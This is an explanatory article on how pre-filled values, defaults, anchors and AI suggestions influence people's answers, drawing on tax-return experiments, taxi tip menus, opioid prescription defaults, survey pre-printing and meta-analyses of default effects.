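# How pre-filled forms and AI drafts shape decisions before a person reviews them

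## What a pre-filled input is and how its influence is measured

A pre-filled input is a figure, answer, text or ordering that is already in a form or on a screen when a person first sees it, and that the person must then check, change or approve. For example, tax authorities enter wage data in returns before taxpayers open them, survey interviewers read back last year's answer, and AI systems draft letters or propose labels for documents. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers studied how such starting points affect final answers decades before AI systems began to supply them, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

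Suppose a taxpayer opens an online return and finds 3,000 already entered as side income. The tax office took the figure from a client's report. She earned 4,000, because a second client paid her 1,000 and did not report it. She can correct the figure or submit the return unchanged.

### Defaults, anchors, frames and AI inputs

The 3,000 is a pre-filled value because it was in the field when she first saw it. It is also a default, the outcome that takes effect if the person changes nothing. Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017), in *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, call a filled-in tax field "effectively a default". A default doesn't need a form field. For example, an employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. The default effect is the difference in final answers caused by which value was the default.

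Anchoring is the pull of a number seen first on a later estimate, even when the person rejects the number. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, some participants were asked whether the United Nations has more or fewer than 65 African members, and others whether it has more or fewer than 12. Both groups then estimated the actual number, and the average answer was 48.22 after the 65 and 26.36 after the 12. Unlike a default, neither figure would have become the answer if a participant had done nothing. A pre-filled value can act as a default for a taxpayer who leaves it and as an anchor for one who types over it.

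A frame changes how an outcome is described but not the starting point. For example, a tax office can describe the same difference of 50 as a surcharge for filing late or as a discount that late filers lose. If people file earlier under one wording than the other, that is a framing effect. If the office instead pre-filled the income box with a different number, it would be changing the default.

An AI suggestion is a single value, label or recommendation that an AI system offers for a person to accept or correct. Whether it is also a default depends on how the screen presents it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed online workers a company's emissions figure "according to the AI" and had them mark it correct or incorrect. The figure was not a default, because workers had to click to accept it. If it had already been filled in above a submit button, it would have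 been a default as well. An AI draft is text that an AI system writes for a person to edit, approve or send. Unlike a suggestion, it has no single value to correct, because the AI system's choices include the wording, the emphasis and what to leave out. A ranking puts options in an order and influences decisions through their position, while the description of each option stays the same. If the top option is already ticked, the ranking also contains a default.

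Review is the step in which a person, the reviewer, must check a pre-filled value, draft or ranking before it takes effect. Approval is easier to observe than checking, which causes much of the difficulty with measurement. A reviewer who compared a figure with the invoices can leave the same record as one who only pressed the approve button.

### The pull of a pre-filled value

Write x for the true value, d for the pre-filled value and r for the value that the person reports. Then

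r = x + w(d − x)

and w, the weight of the pre-filled value, measures how far it pulled the answer. Solved for the weight, w = (r − x) / (d − x). At w = 0 the person reports the truth regardless of what was in the box. At w = 1 the pre-filled value goes through untouched.

Suppose 100 taxpayers each have 4,000 of side income and a form pre-filled with 3,000. Thirty leave the 3,000 and seventy correct it to 4,000. The mean report is (30 × 3,000 + 70 × 4,000) / 100 = 3,700, so w = (3,700 − 4,000) / (3,000 − 4,000) = 0.3.

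The mean is also the same if all 100 people type 3,700, each moving 30% of the way towards the pre-filled 3,000. This is more plausible for cash jobs, business mileage or hours worked at home, which people reconstruct from memory, than for income they can add up from invoices. Anchors can affect judgments of that sort. *What have I just done?*, a paper on anchoring and self-knowledge, cites experiments in which a high or low number shifted people's predictions of how many anagrams they could solve.

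| | 30 keep the value, 70 correct it | All 100 move 30% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| Mean report | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| w, from the mean | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Median report | 4,000 | 3,700 |
| People who report 3,000 | 30 | 0 |
| People who report the truth | 70 | 0 |
| Largest individual error | 1,000 | 300 |

The two situations call for different remedies. The thirty keepers could find the right figure but haven't entered it, so the obvious remedy to try is one that makes them look, such as an empty box, a prompt or a required entry. A prompt does little for the 100 people who have already looked and typed 3,700 in good faith. They need something to check against, such as payment records, or a chance to write down their own figure before they see the office's. An auditor who only follows up gaps above 500 would find thirty cases in the first population and none in the second, although the same 30,000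 of income is missing from both. Choosing a remedy therefore requires the individual answers, not just the average.

### What to use for x

Outside a worked example, x is often hard to choose. It could be the true value or what people would have reported with an empty box, and the two can differ widely. Fonseca and Grimshaw had 554 UK taxpayers file a return for an invented person whose income was listed on a profile sheet, and when the income box was empty only 75% entered the correct amount. Measuring from the true value would attribute errors like these to the default, even though people make them without one. If the taxpayers in the worked example would have averaged 3,900 with an empty box, because some forget a job and others deliberately understate their income, then the weight measured from that baseline is (3,700 − 3,900) / (3,000 − 3,900), or about 0.22.

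When people make estimates, the wrong baseline can even reverse the sign of the measured influence. The United Nations has 54 African members, and participants who saw the anchor 65 answered 48.22 on average. Using the true number as the baseline gives a weight of about −0.5, which implies that the anchor moved their answers away from 65. Much more likely, they would have guessed even lower without the anchor, and it raised their answers.

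One solution is a comparison group that sees no number. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman collected estimates from such a group and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. Their anchoring index is the pull formula with the comparison group's median in place of x. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* uses the same index but substitutes an official prevalence figure for the missing median, because respondents in a pre-survey had found it hard to estimate how common these diseases are without a hint. This substitution brings back the problem of the African members.

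The other solution is to assign two different starting values at random. Each group then has the same x on average, and subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

w = (r₁ − r₂) / (d₁ − d₂)

For the African members this gives (48.22 − 26.36) / (65 − 12), or 0.41. *Twin-2K-500* also has a question on the height of the tallest redwood. Its anchors of 1,000 and 85 feet led to average answers of 839.18 and 165.00, which gives a weight of 0.74. *Fooling with facts* (2019), a large online experiment, reports a mean index of 0.61 over its questions, compared with 0.49 for Jacowitz and Kahneman. It attributes the high value to its hints, which usually carried past values of the quantity in question and so looked relevant. A figure from the tax office looks even more relevant, so weights measured with arbitrary anchors may not apply to forms.

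The published version of this index uses medians, which suit free estimates, where a few people answer wildly, but work badly for forms. If 30 of 100 taxpayers keep the pre-filled figure, the median entry is 4,000 whether the box held 3,000 or 5,000, so the index is 0. If 51 keep it, the index jumps to 1.

Researchers on advice-taking avoid the baseline problem by asking each person for a baseline. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes the judge-advisor system, in which a person gives an estimate, sees somebody else's, and then gives a final one. The weight of the advice is the shift from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. This is w with the person's own first answer as x. It gives a value for each individual, which distinguishes keepers from compromisers. But the method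 requires people to commit to a number before seeing the advice, a step that a pre-filled form removes.

The weight w also varies with the distance between the pre-filled value and the person's own estimate. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, participants gave a first estimate and then saw anchors at set distances from it. Their answers moved about halfway toward near and middling anchors, but the movement levelled off between anchors 60% and 80% away from the first estimate. If a person shifts by 30% of their first estimate at both distances, w falls from 0.5 at the nearer anchor to below 0.4 at the farther one. A weight measured with slightly wrong pre-filled values may therefore not apply when the errors are large.

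An initial figure can shift a person's estimate without changing their decision. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects on doctors' judgments of risk, but the treatments the doctors chose did not differ between the high and low anchors. Measuring the number is enough for a tax return, where the number is the decision, but when a figure only informs a later choice, researchers have to measure that choice as well.

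### Acceptance, pull and error detection

The acceptance rate, the share of pre-filled values that people leave unchanged, is the easiest statistic to collect. By itself it doesn't establish influence, because the values may be right. When d equals x, the formula gives r = x for every w. Suppose reviewers leave 95 of 100 values unchanged and correct the other five. The acceptance rate is 95% whether only those five were wrong and the reviewers caught every error, or twenty were wrong and they caught a quarter of them.

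Good results are ambiguous in the same way. When Fonseca and Grimshaw pre-filled the income box correctly, the share of correct entries in it rose from 75% to 99%. That gain is a fair argument for pre-filling, but it does not show how many of the people with correct entries checked the pre-filled figure.

Experimenters plant known errors in pre-filled forms to separate people who keep a wrong value from people who change it. Fonseca and Grimshaw gave some participants a pre-filled box that omitted one of two income sources and others a box that counted one source twice. *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance* reports a similar comparison of returns that were left blank or pre-filled with correct, too-high or too-low figures. Of the 43 participants in Fonseca and Grimshaw's too-low condition who under-reported, 27 had kept the pre-filled figure and 16 had changed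 it. Of the 27 who kept it, 15 were honest in the rest of the return and the other 12 also evaded elsewhere. A limitation of the design is that every participant had the right figures on a sheet, which a taxpayer working from receipts does not.

When researchers can't set the correct answer themselves, they can sometimes find it in records. In *Dependent Interviewing and Sub-Optimal Responding*, Eggs and Jäckle (2015) studied a survey in which respondents hear their earlier answer before they describe their current situation. They linked the answers to administrative data on welfare benefits and found that a large proportion of respondents accepted earlier information that was false. The respondents were answering from real memories of their own lives, but the check is only as accurate as the benefit records.

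Beck and colleagues use several rates to measure how well a person reviews a set of suggestions. Their 2,784 participants each checked ten figures presented as AI output, which the researchers had actually prepared by hand. The scoring covered seven of these figures, four wrong and three right. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that a person marks as correct, and error detection is 100% minus that share. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that a person marks as wrong. Accuracy is the share of all suggestions that the person handles correctly.

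A person who accepts all seven values has an undercorrection rate of 100%, no overcorrection and an accuracy of 3/7, or 43%. A person who rejects all seven has an accuracy of 57%. These accuracy figures mean little without the share of errors, because rejecting everything scores higher here only because the researchers planted more errors than correct values. If 95 of 100 values were correct, accepting everything would score 95% and rejecting everything would score 5%.

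Error detection scores can also differ when pull is the same. If 30 of the 100 taxpayers keep the 3,000 and 70 correct it, undercorrection is 30% and w is 0.3. If all 100 type 3,700, w is still 0.3 and none of the reports is right, but a score that counts changes shows perfect detection because everyone changed the wrong value.

The share of errors people catch also depends on which kinds the experimenters plant. In the study by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of the figures with a typo, such as two swapped digits, but 31% of those that were wrong only under the definitions taught in the tutorial.

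## Why people keep a value that is already there

A taxpayer who leaves a wrong pre-filled income of 3,000 unchanged may have wanted to avoid searching for her invoices (effort). She may have assumed that the tax office knew her income better than she did (implied endorsement), or she may have come to see 3,000 as her income and felt that a change needed a reason (the default as a reference point). If she typed 3,700 instead, the 3,000 may have pulled her estimate down (anchoring). These explanations come from psychology and economics. Several can apply to the same person at once, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when the form changes. The table gives the prediction for each one acting alone.

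| | Changing the value becomes easier | The person distrusts its source | The value is plainly arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and inertia | Fewer people keep it | No direct change | No direct change |
| Implied endorsement | Little change | Fewer people keep it | The effect disappears |
| Reference point | Little change | Little change if it still feels like the current state | Little change if it still feels like the current state |
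| Anchoring | Little change in what people type | The pull weakens but remains | The pull weakens but remains |

### Effort and inertia

Keeping a pre-filled value takes no work. To change it, a person has to suspect that it is wrong, find the right value and enter it. According to the effort account, she does this only if the loss from leaving the value outweighs the effort of changing it. Suppose a wrong entry on her tax return would cost her $20, and she would pay $30 to avoid looking for the invoice with the right value. She leaves the entry alone. If a search button reduced the $30 to $10, she would correct the entry, even if her opinion of the tax office stayed the same.

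Taxi tips show how people respond when replacing a suggested value takes less effort but the screen stays the same. A passenger who pays by card in a New York yellow taxi sees a few suggested percentages and can press one or type another amount. Typing takes the same few taps at any fare, but the arithmetic is much easier when the fare is a multiple of $10. Donkor (2021), in *The Economic Value of Norm Conformity and Menu-Opt-Out Costs*, found that passengers chose from the menu less often at those fares. His estimate of the cost of opting out of the menu was also lower at those fares, by a factor of 18.

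Across all fares, Donkor valued the effort of working out and entering a tip at $0.92, or 7.8% of the average fare. He inferred this from passengers entering their own amounts more often as fares rise and a 20% tip becomes more expensive. An estimate made this way can include reasons for choosing from the menu other than avoiding arithmetic. If working out and typing a tip takes ten seconds, $0.92 amounts to about $330 an hour, which is hard to believe as the value of mental effort alone. The estimate also depends heavily on the model, since a 2019 draft by Donkor put it at $1.89.

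*Paying for Integers*, by Cross and Zhang, reports a conflicting result from the same taxis. They estimate that passengers are 25 to 30 percentage points more likely to accept a suggested tip if it comes to a whole number of dollars. On a $10 fare the 20% button comes to exactly $2, so this implies more menu tips at such fares, but Donkor found fewer. His way of counting doesn't explain the difference. The taxi records contain only the amount, so he counts any tip that equals a menu percentage as a menu choice. That would include a $2 tip that a passenger typed in on a $10 fare, which should have raised his share of menu tips at those fares.

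The effort account also implies that people abandon a default more readily when it is bad for them. *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects* (Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues, 2023) tested this in Medicare Part D, the American public programme for prescription drug insurance, which places low-income members in a default plan at random. Members were about as passive in plans that suited them badly as in those that suited them well, even when staying meant a substantial loss of medication. The paper attributes active choice mostly to passing shocks that draw people's attention. Passive members therefore seem to have never considered the question, rather than to have weighed the costs and benefits of switching. A reminder might help such people more than an easier form, since they may never open the form.

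Time pressure also makes people more likely to keep a default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one on a nationally representative sample, in which defaults had a larger advantage when people decided quickly and little or none when they took longer. A good default can itself shorten the decision. In *Defaults and Attention*, Caplin and Martin measured attention by decision time and found that some people responded to a high-quality default by "dropping out", or accepting it without looking at the options. This saves effort and does little harm if the default is usually right, but people who drop out will miss the occasional wrong one.

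### Implied endorsement

A person can also keep a value because she infers that whoever chose it had a reason, such as better information or an opinion about what she should do. She gives that reason some weight, and she is often right to do so.

Suppose the taxpayer reconstructs her side income from memory with a typical error of 400, and the tax office's figure has a typical error of 200. If the two errors are independent and neither source is biased, the most accurate combination of the two gives the office's figure a weight of

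w = 400² / (400² + 200²) = 0.8

with her own estimate as x. A pull of 0.8 would then be good judgment. The same formula produces the predictions in the table. Distrust means that she assumes a larger error in the office's figure, and at 800 the weight falls to 0.2. An arbitrary number contains no information, so its weight should be zero.

In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) used organ donation to study what people infer from a default. People who had to choose a default policy tended to pick the one that matched their own view of donation, and others inferred the policymaker's view from the default. An experiment by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers comes closer to isolating how this inference affects decisions. As Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) describe it in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, defaults worked less well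 on people who did not trust whoever had set them. Distrust does not affect how hard it is to change a box, so effort alone cannot explain that result.

### The default as a reference point

People judge many outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and a default can become that starting point. The person then treats the default as something she already has, and gives more weight to what she would lose by switching than to what she would gain. This can happen even if nobody recommends the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010) in which a policy became more attractive when the researchers arbitrarily labelled it the status quo.

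Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, describes a thought process that could lead people to keep a default. According to the theory, people work out what they prefer by asking themselves a series of questions. They first look for reasons to keep the option they already have, then for reasons to switch. Recalling the first set of reasons interferes with recalling the second, so people think of fewer reasons to switch, and the default looks better than it would have if they had asked the questions in the opposite order.

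In *Partitioning default effects* (2011), Dinner, Johnson and colleagues asked participants to choose between cheap, inefficient incandescent bulbs and expensive, efficient fluorescent ones. About 44% chose the incandescent bulb when it was the default, compared with about 20% when the fluorescent bulb was. The researchers also recorded the thoughts behind the choices and found that changing the order of those thoughts reduced the default effect. Effort and endorsement don't explain this reduction, because the default and its source stayed the same.

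The taxpayer is recalling a fact rather than choosing a bulb by preference, but her search of her memory could follow the same sequence. She sees 3,000, looks for a reason it might be right and remembers the client who paid it. She may then stop before she remembers the second client. Starting the form with the question "Did anyone else pay you this year?" would reverse this sequence. Query theory predicts that this would help even if the 3,000 stayed in the box and were no easier to correct.

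### Anchoring and insufficient adjustment

Anchoring applies to people who produce their own answer. According to the adjustment account, they start from the number they are shown, move away from it and stop at the first value that seems plausible. A taxpayer who thinks she drove between 4,000 and 5,000 miles for work would raise a pre-filled 3,000 to 4,000, but would lower a pre-filled 6,000 only to 5,000.

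In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimates were 25 after the 10 and 45 after the 65, a weight of (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. The wheel isolates anchoring well because its number was not a default and participants had no reason to take it as advice about Africa.

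The reason people stop adjusting too early is less clear. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) found that people stop at the first plausible value unless they are able and willing to search further, but they studied starting points that people had thought of themselves. When someone else supplies the number, as on a form, another possible explanation is that people first consider whether it could be right, which brings supporting facts to mind. The remedy depends on the explanation, because more time and motivation should help people who stop too early, while people who have thought mainly of supporting facts need contrary ones.

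### Suggested tips in taxis

Field data show how much these mechanisms matter when real money is involved, but rarely separate their effects. The suggested percentages on a taxi screen, which economists usually call default tips, are not strictly defaults, because a passenger has to act to leave one, as Hoover (2020) makes clear in *Asking for Too Much*. The screen offers a few easy choices, and a passenger who wants a different tip has to type it.

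In *Default Tips*, Haggag and Paci (2014) analysed over 13 million rides with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just below and just above a threshold. On some screens, according to econlife (2017), fares below $15 came with tip buttons for $2, $3 and $4. Above the threshold, the buttons were for 20%, 25% and 30%, or $3.00, $3.75 and $4.50 on a $15 fare. Rides just below and just above $15 are otherwise much the same, so a jump in tips at that point must come from the buttons. Haggag and Paci found a large effect on tips, and also found that more passengers left no tip by card when the suggestions were higher.

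Donkor studied a change in the tip menu on one company's screens, where the options rose from 15%, 20% and 25% to 20%, 25% and 30% on 8 February 2011. The average tip rose from 17.45% of the fare in the year before the change to 18.84% in the year after, or about 0.28 percentage points for each point added to the options. The share of passengers who tipped 15% fell from 30% to 4%, and the share who chose any menu option fell from 58% to 47%. Many people therefore rejected the new suggestions, while others tipped more than they used to. Unlike Haggag and Paci, Donkor saw no change in the share who left no tip. He compared two different years, so other changes between them could have affected the averages.

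Hoover used differences between the two companies that supplied the screens, and the timing of installation, to estimate that raising the suggested tips by five percentage points added about $0.57 to a tip. Five per cent of Donkor's average fare of $11.85 is $0.59. If fares in Hoover's data were similar, tips rose by nearly as much as the suggestions, whereas Donkor's figures imply that they rose by about a quarter as much.

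The fares in multiples of $10 indicate that effort explains part of the pattern, and information seems to explain another part. Donkor estimates that passengers kept more closely to the tipping norm when the menu showed higher options, perhaps because they took the options as a sign of what people pay. In a later analysis of the same kind of data, Hoover found that suggestions have more influence in unfamiliar settings (University of Michigan School of Information, *Being prompted to tip more can influence you*). A passenger who types 15% on every ride already knows what she considers normal, so she learns little from the menu.

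### Default pill counts in prescriptions

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the quantity field often already contains a number. This number is a default in the strict sense, but the doctor can easily type over it, and doctors know much more about how much to prescribe than most people know about tipping.

Chiu and colleagues (2018) studied a hospital system that lowered the default for opioid painkillers after surgery from 30 pills to 12. Prescriptions for exactly 30 pills fell from 39.7% to 12.9% of the total, and those for exactly 12 rose from 2.1% to 24.6%. The median fell from 30 to 20, which was never the default. Some surgeons evidently accepted the default, while others chose their own number, possibly a lower one than before. But the study compared periods before and after the change, at a time when American doctors were already under pressure to prescribe fewer opioids.

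Randomised studies remove that doubt. Montoy and colleagues (2020) changed the default in two emergency departments every four weeks, switching at random between settings that included 5, 10 and 15 tablets and an empty field. Over 4,320 prescriptions, each extra tablet in the default led to 0.19 extra tablets prescribed. This puts the pull w at 0.19, well below the 0.36 for the wheel of fortune. In a larger trial, Bachhuber and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York either to a default of 10 tablets or to no change. The new default raised the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer by 7.6 percentage points and lowered the average quantity by about two tablets.

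Typing a number takes a second or two, so the effort of changing the field is unlikely to explain all of this. A busy doctor may not look at the field, or may read the number as the hospital's view of a normal quantity. These trials don't show which explanation is right, because they changed the number but not who appeared to have set it. They also can't show whether the prescriptions became more accurate, because nobody knew the right quantity for each patient. Some patients can end up with too few pills when the default is smaller, or too many when it is larger.

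### Earlier answers printed in survey forms

When researchers survey the same people again, they can print each person's previous answers on the new questionnaire. The concern is that people will copy those answers. Holmberg (2004), in *Pre-printing Effects in Official Statistics*, tested this in a Swedish survey of commercial rents and found the opposite on several measures.

The annual questionnaire covered 14 months, and its first two months were also the last two in the previous year's questionnaire. Owners therefore reported the rent for those months twice, and the answers should have matched. Holmberg randomly assigned 1,115 buildings with earlier reports to three versions of the form: one without earlier values, one with the values for December 1999, and one with the values for both December and January. The earlier values appeared beside the fields, which the owners still had to fill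 in.

| Office premises | No earlier values | December printed | December and January printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio of new to old answer, December | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Answers more than 25% away from the earlier one | 14.0% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Same rental income reported for December 1999 and December 2000 | 30.3% | 17.6% | 23.1% |

Without the earlier figure as a reminder, owners reported rents that were on average 6% higher than those they had reported for the same month a year before. That is a serious error in a survey that measures changes of a few per cent. One owner of an industrial building gave a figure 1,016% above the earlier one. More surprisingly, the last row shows that reports of no change over the year were most common on the forms with nothing printed. Holmberg suspects that owners had trouble finding rents from almost a year and a half earlier and filled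 in something close to the current rent. If so, the printed value helped because somebody had reported it when the rent was recent, which gave it a smaller error in the formula above than the owner's memory.

Holmberg had no true rents to check the answers against, and agreement with an earlier answer does not prove accuracy, because an owner may have copied an old mistake. He also found a hint of anchoring in the answers for the new months. The groups with printed values showed slightly less change from the previous year's reports, although the difference was not statistically significant. The printed figures were only reminders, but a few owners treated them as defaults and left the fields blank because they agreed with the figures and thought no entry was necessary.

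The interview equivalent of pre-filling a form is dependent interviewing, in which the interviewer uses a respondent's earlier answer to ask about their current situation. Holmberg cites work by O'Muircheartaigh on the US Current Population Survey, where answers varied less between repeated interviews when interviewers had the earlier data. But this consistency doesn't show that the answers were accurate, because the respondents who confirmed false information in Eggs and Jäckle's study would also have looked consistent.

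Respondents may be more likely to keep an old answer if they hear it before giving a new one. In proactive dependent interviewing, the interviewer states the old answer first ("Last time you said you worked at a bakery. Is that still the case?"). In the reactive form, respondents answer on their own, and the interviewer mentions the old answer only if the two differ. This should reduce both anchoring and easy agreement, but respondents lose the memory aid that seems to have helped the Swedish owners.

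### Pre-filled insurance claims

People sometimes have a motive to change a pre-filled figure. Morrison and Ruffle (2020) studied this in the laboratory in *Insurable losses, pre-filled claims forms and honesty in reporting*. Participants earned money, then rolled two dice and reported the result, which determined how much of their earnings they lost. Some had bought insurance that paid out whatever loss they reported. Participants rolled in private, so the researchers could detect dishonesty only across the group, by comparing the reports with the odds.

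Pre-filling the form with the most probable outcome "only modestly" constrained dishonest reports, among both insured and uninsured participants. This may be partly because even the most likely outcome of a dice roll is usually wrong. If the form used the sum of two dice, for example, the most likely entry would be 7, which comes up on average once in six rolls. Honest participants would have had to change the entry most of the time, so a change would not have looked suspicious. A dishonest claimant would find it harder to justify changing a verified repair bill that an insurer had pre-filled.

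The same experiments found more dishonesty among the insured, but in a later study with randomly assigned premiums, Morrison and Ruffle (2025) found only a small difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that insurance makes people inflate their losses is therefore weaker than the first study suggested. On pre-filling, the first study mainly shows that a figure already in a box has limited influence on people who know the truth and profit from a different answer. People filing tax returns have the same motive, but they are also unsure what the tax authority already knows.

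### The average default effect and the spread around it

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice. The average default effect was 0.68 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points. The team compared the 0.68 average with results from other meta-analyses, which had found about 0.23 for healthy-eating interventions and 0.31 for the framing of risky choices.

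The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and in two the default significantly reduced uptake. About 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. The confidence interval concerns only the average, so it is a poor guide to the effect in a new study. If nearly all the variation is real, a rough calculation from the width of that interval gives a standard deviation of about 0.58 for the true effects. A new default could then plausibly have an effect anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.8.

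To explain why the effects varied, two trained raters scored each study on how strongly its default suggested a recommendation, how much effort switching took, and how far the default felt like the status quo. Effects were larger where the raters saw more endorsement or a stronger status quo. Effort made no significant difference, but the studies hardly varied it, so they can't show that it doesn't matter. Chile raised the effort far beyond anything in these experiments when it replaced a tick box for refusing organ donation with a notarised statement. The raters' scores also stood in for measurements of what participants thought, and even combined with the other study characteristics, they left most of the variation unexplained. Lemken, in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, also warns against reading mechanisms into studies after the fact.

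Publication bias could distort the average. Suppose a default has a true effect of 0.2 and researchers test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error is about 0.2, so only estimates above roughly 0.39 are statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least about twice the true effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this bias and found no sign that small effects were missing. One correction even added eight large effects, raising the average to 0.80. They advise caution because such tests are unreliable when effects vary this much.

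The dispute sharpened over nudges in general, meaning changes to how choices are presented that leave every option available. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and reported an average effect of 0.43, with defaults among the most effective techniques. Mertens and colleagues acknowledged signs of publication bias. In a reply, *No Evidence for Nudging after Adjusting for Publication Bias*, Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data by averaging over many models of how journals might select results. This reduced the estimate to 0.04, with an interval from 0 to 0.14. They judged the evidence inconclusive for interventions that change the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults. Even with an average near zero, some techniques could work well while many don't.

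DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, obtained the complete records of two American nudge units, which run trials for government agencies, so they did not have to model the missing studies. They compared the units' 126 trials, covering 23 million people, with trials in academic journals. The published nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, and the units' nudges raised it by 1.4. They attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by the small size of many academic trials. Most of the units' trials changed letters, emails and other messages, however, so the 1.4-point figure is not an estimate of the effect of changing a pre-filled number on a form.

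## Pre-filled tax returns: correct, too low and too high

Experiments with tax returns measure the effect of a pre-filled number more directly, because researchers can choose the number and know the correct one. The results matter to many governments. *Prefilled income tax returns and tax compliance* (Kotakorpi and Laamanen, 2016) cites an OECD survey in which almost half of 56 tax authorities pre-filled returns to some extent. Authorities mostly rely on reports from third parties such as employers and banks, which can be late, incomplete or wrong. These errors can reduce tax revenue if the pre-filled figure is too low, or cost the taxpayer money if it is too high.

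### Filing a return for an invented taxpayer

Fonseca and Grimshaw ran their experiment online with 554 UK taxpayers in early 2015. The invented person's profile listed two payments for self-employed work, 25,200 from a local authority and 27,100 from a company, so the correct entry for self-employment income was 52,300. It also listed 20,000 in rent, 2,500 in travel costs, and property costs that depended on a die the participant rolled. Amounts were in an experimental currency worth £0.50 per 1,000 units. Participants received the person's income, minus the tax they declared and any fines.

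Evading tax left participants better off on average. The tax rate was 40%, and a participant caught in an audit owed the missing tax plus a penalty of half that amount. The chance of an audit was higher for people who declared less, but it never exceeded 10%. Even at 10%, evading £1 of tax cost £0.15 on average (0.10 × 1.50).

The box for self-employment income was either blank or pre-filled with a total that was correct, one payment too low or one payment too high. The form also showed the payments the tax authority had on record, so participants could see what was missing or doubled. Three further versions combined the too-low total with a lock or a message.

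Suppose the form left out the 27,100 payment and so showed 25,200. A participant who didn't correct it saved 27,100 × 0.40 = 10,840 units of tax, or £5.42. At that declared income, the chance of an audit was 6.6%, and an audit would have cost 10,840 × 1.5 = 16,260 units. Leaving the error alone therefore gained a participant 10,840 − 0.066 × 16,260, or about 9,770 units, on average. This was worth £4.88, roughly a sixth of participants' average earnings.

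The table shows the results for all seven versions. The shares of correct returns are calculated from Fonseca and Grimshaw's regression estimates. They leave out the property costs because nobody could check the die rolls. The last column is 40% of the difference in average declared income.

| Self-employment income on the form | Correct returns | Average declared net income | Tax per return, compared with the blank form |
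|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 68% | 58,629 | – |
| Correct | 73% | 61,936 | +1,323 |
| Too high | 39% | 67,711 | +3,633 |
| Too low | 46% | 49,456 | −3,669 |
| Too low, locked field | 30% | 44,547 | −5,633 |
| Too low, constant message | 46% | 52,190 | −2,576 |
| Too low, triggered message | 57% | 55,660 | −1,188 |

The rise in correct entries from 75% to 99% applied only to the pre-filled box. The share of returns that were correct throughout rose from 68% to 73%, which is not statistically significant. About 26% of the participants whose form was pre-filled with the correct total had the right figure in that box but an error elsewhere, compared with about 7% of those with the blank form. Some of these people might otherwise have made errors in several boxes, and the pre-filled total prevented only one of those errors. Others may have moved their evasion to the blank boxes.

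Whether correct pre-filling improved compliance depends on the measure. In an earlier version of the paper, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2015) reported that it had no effect, while a University of Exeter briefing on the same project reported that it improves compliance. The number of fully honest returns supports the paper's claim, while the entries in the pre-filled box and the average declared income, which rose significantly, fit the briefing's.

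Pre-filled totals that were wrong in either direction significantly reduced the share of correct returns. Their effects on revenue nearly cancel out, at −3,669 and +3,633 units per return. A tax authority that made both errors equally often and looked only at its revenue would see almost no problem, even though some people were paying too little and others too much.

Average declared income differed by 18,255 between the too-high and too-low forms, while the pre-filled totals differed by 50,400 to 54,200, depending on which payments were doubled and omitted. Dividing the first difference by the second gives a pull w of between 0.34 and 0.36, although this includes any changes that people made in other boxes.

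Fonseca and Grimshaw conclude that authorities should pre-fill only fields for which they have very reliable data, such as wages. A rough estimate from their results is that pre-filling would bring in more tax than a blank form if fewer than about 26% of returns contained an error, assuming every error was a missing payment of this size. This threshold applies only to revenue, and to participants who had the right figures in front of them.

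### Who keeps a wrong value and who exploits it

Fonseca and Grimshaw class 15 of the 43 people who under-reported on the too-low form as passive, because they kept the pre-filled total but were otherwise honest. They class the other 28 as active, and therefore attribute most under-reporting to active choice.

This is true of the total but not of the increase over the blank form, on which 28% of participants under-reported. The regression estimates imply that 82 people received the too-low form, so 34% of them evaded actively and 18% passively. The passive group accounts for about three quarters of the rise from 28% to 52%. Some of these people might have cheated actively on a blank form but had no need to when the pre-filled figure was already too low, so the split doesn't prove that most of the extra under-reporting was innocent.

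Completion times give some evidence of whether people noticed the error. On the blank form, under-reporters took about 90 seconds longer than honest participants, perhaps because they were working out what to hide. Those who kept the too-low total took 142 seconds on average, about the same as honest participants. Fonseca and Grimshaw read this as a sign of inertia, but a person who noticed the missing payment and decided to leave it out would also have finished quickly.

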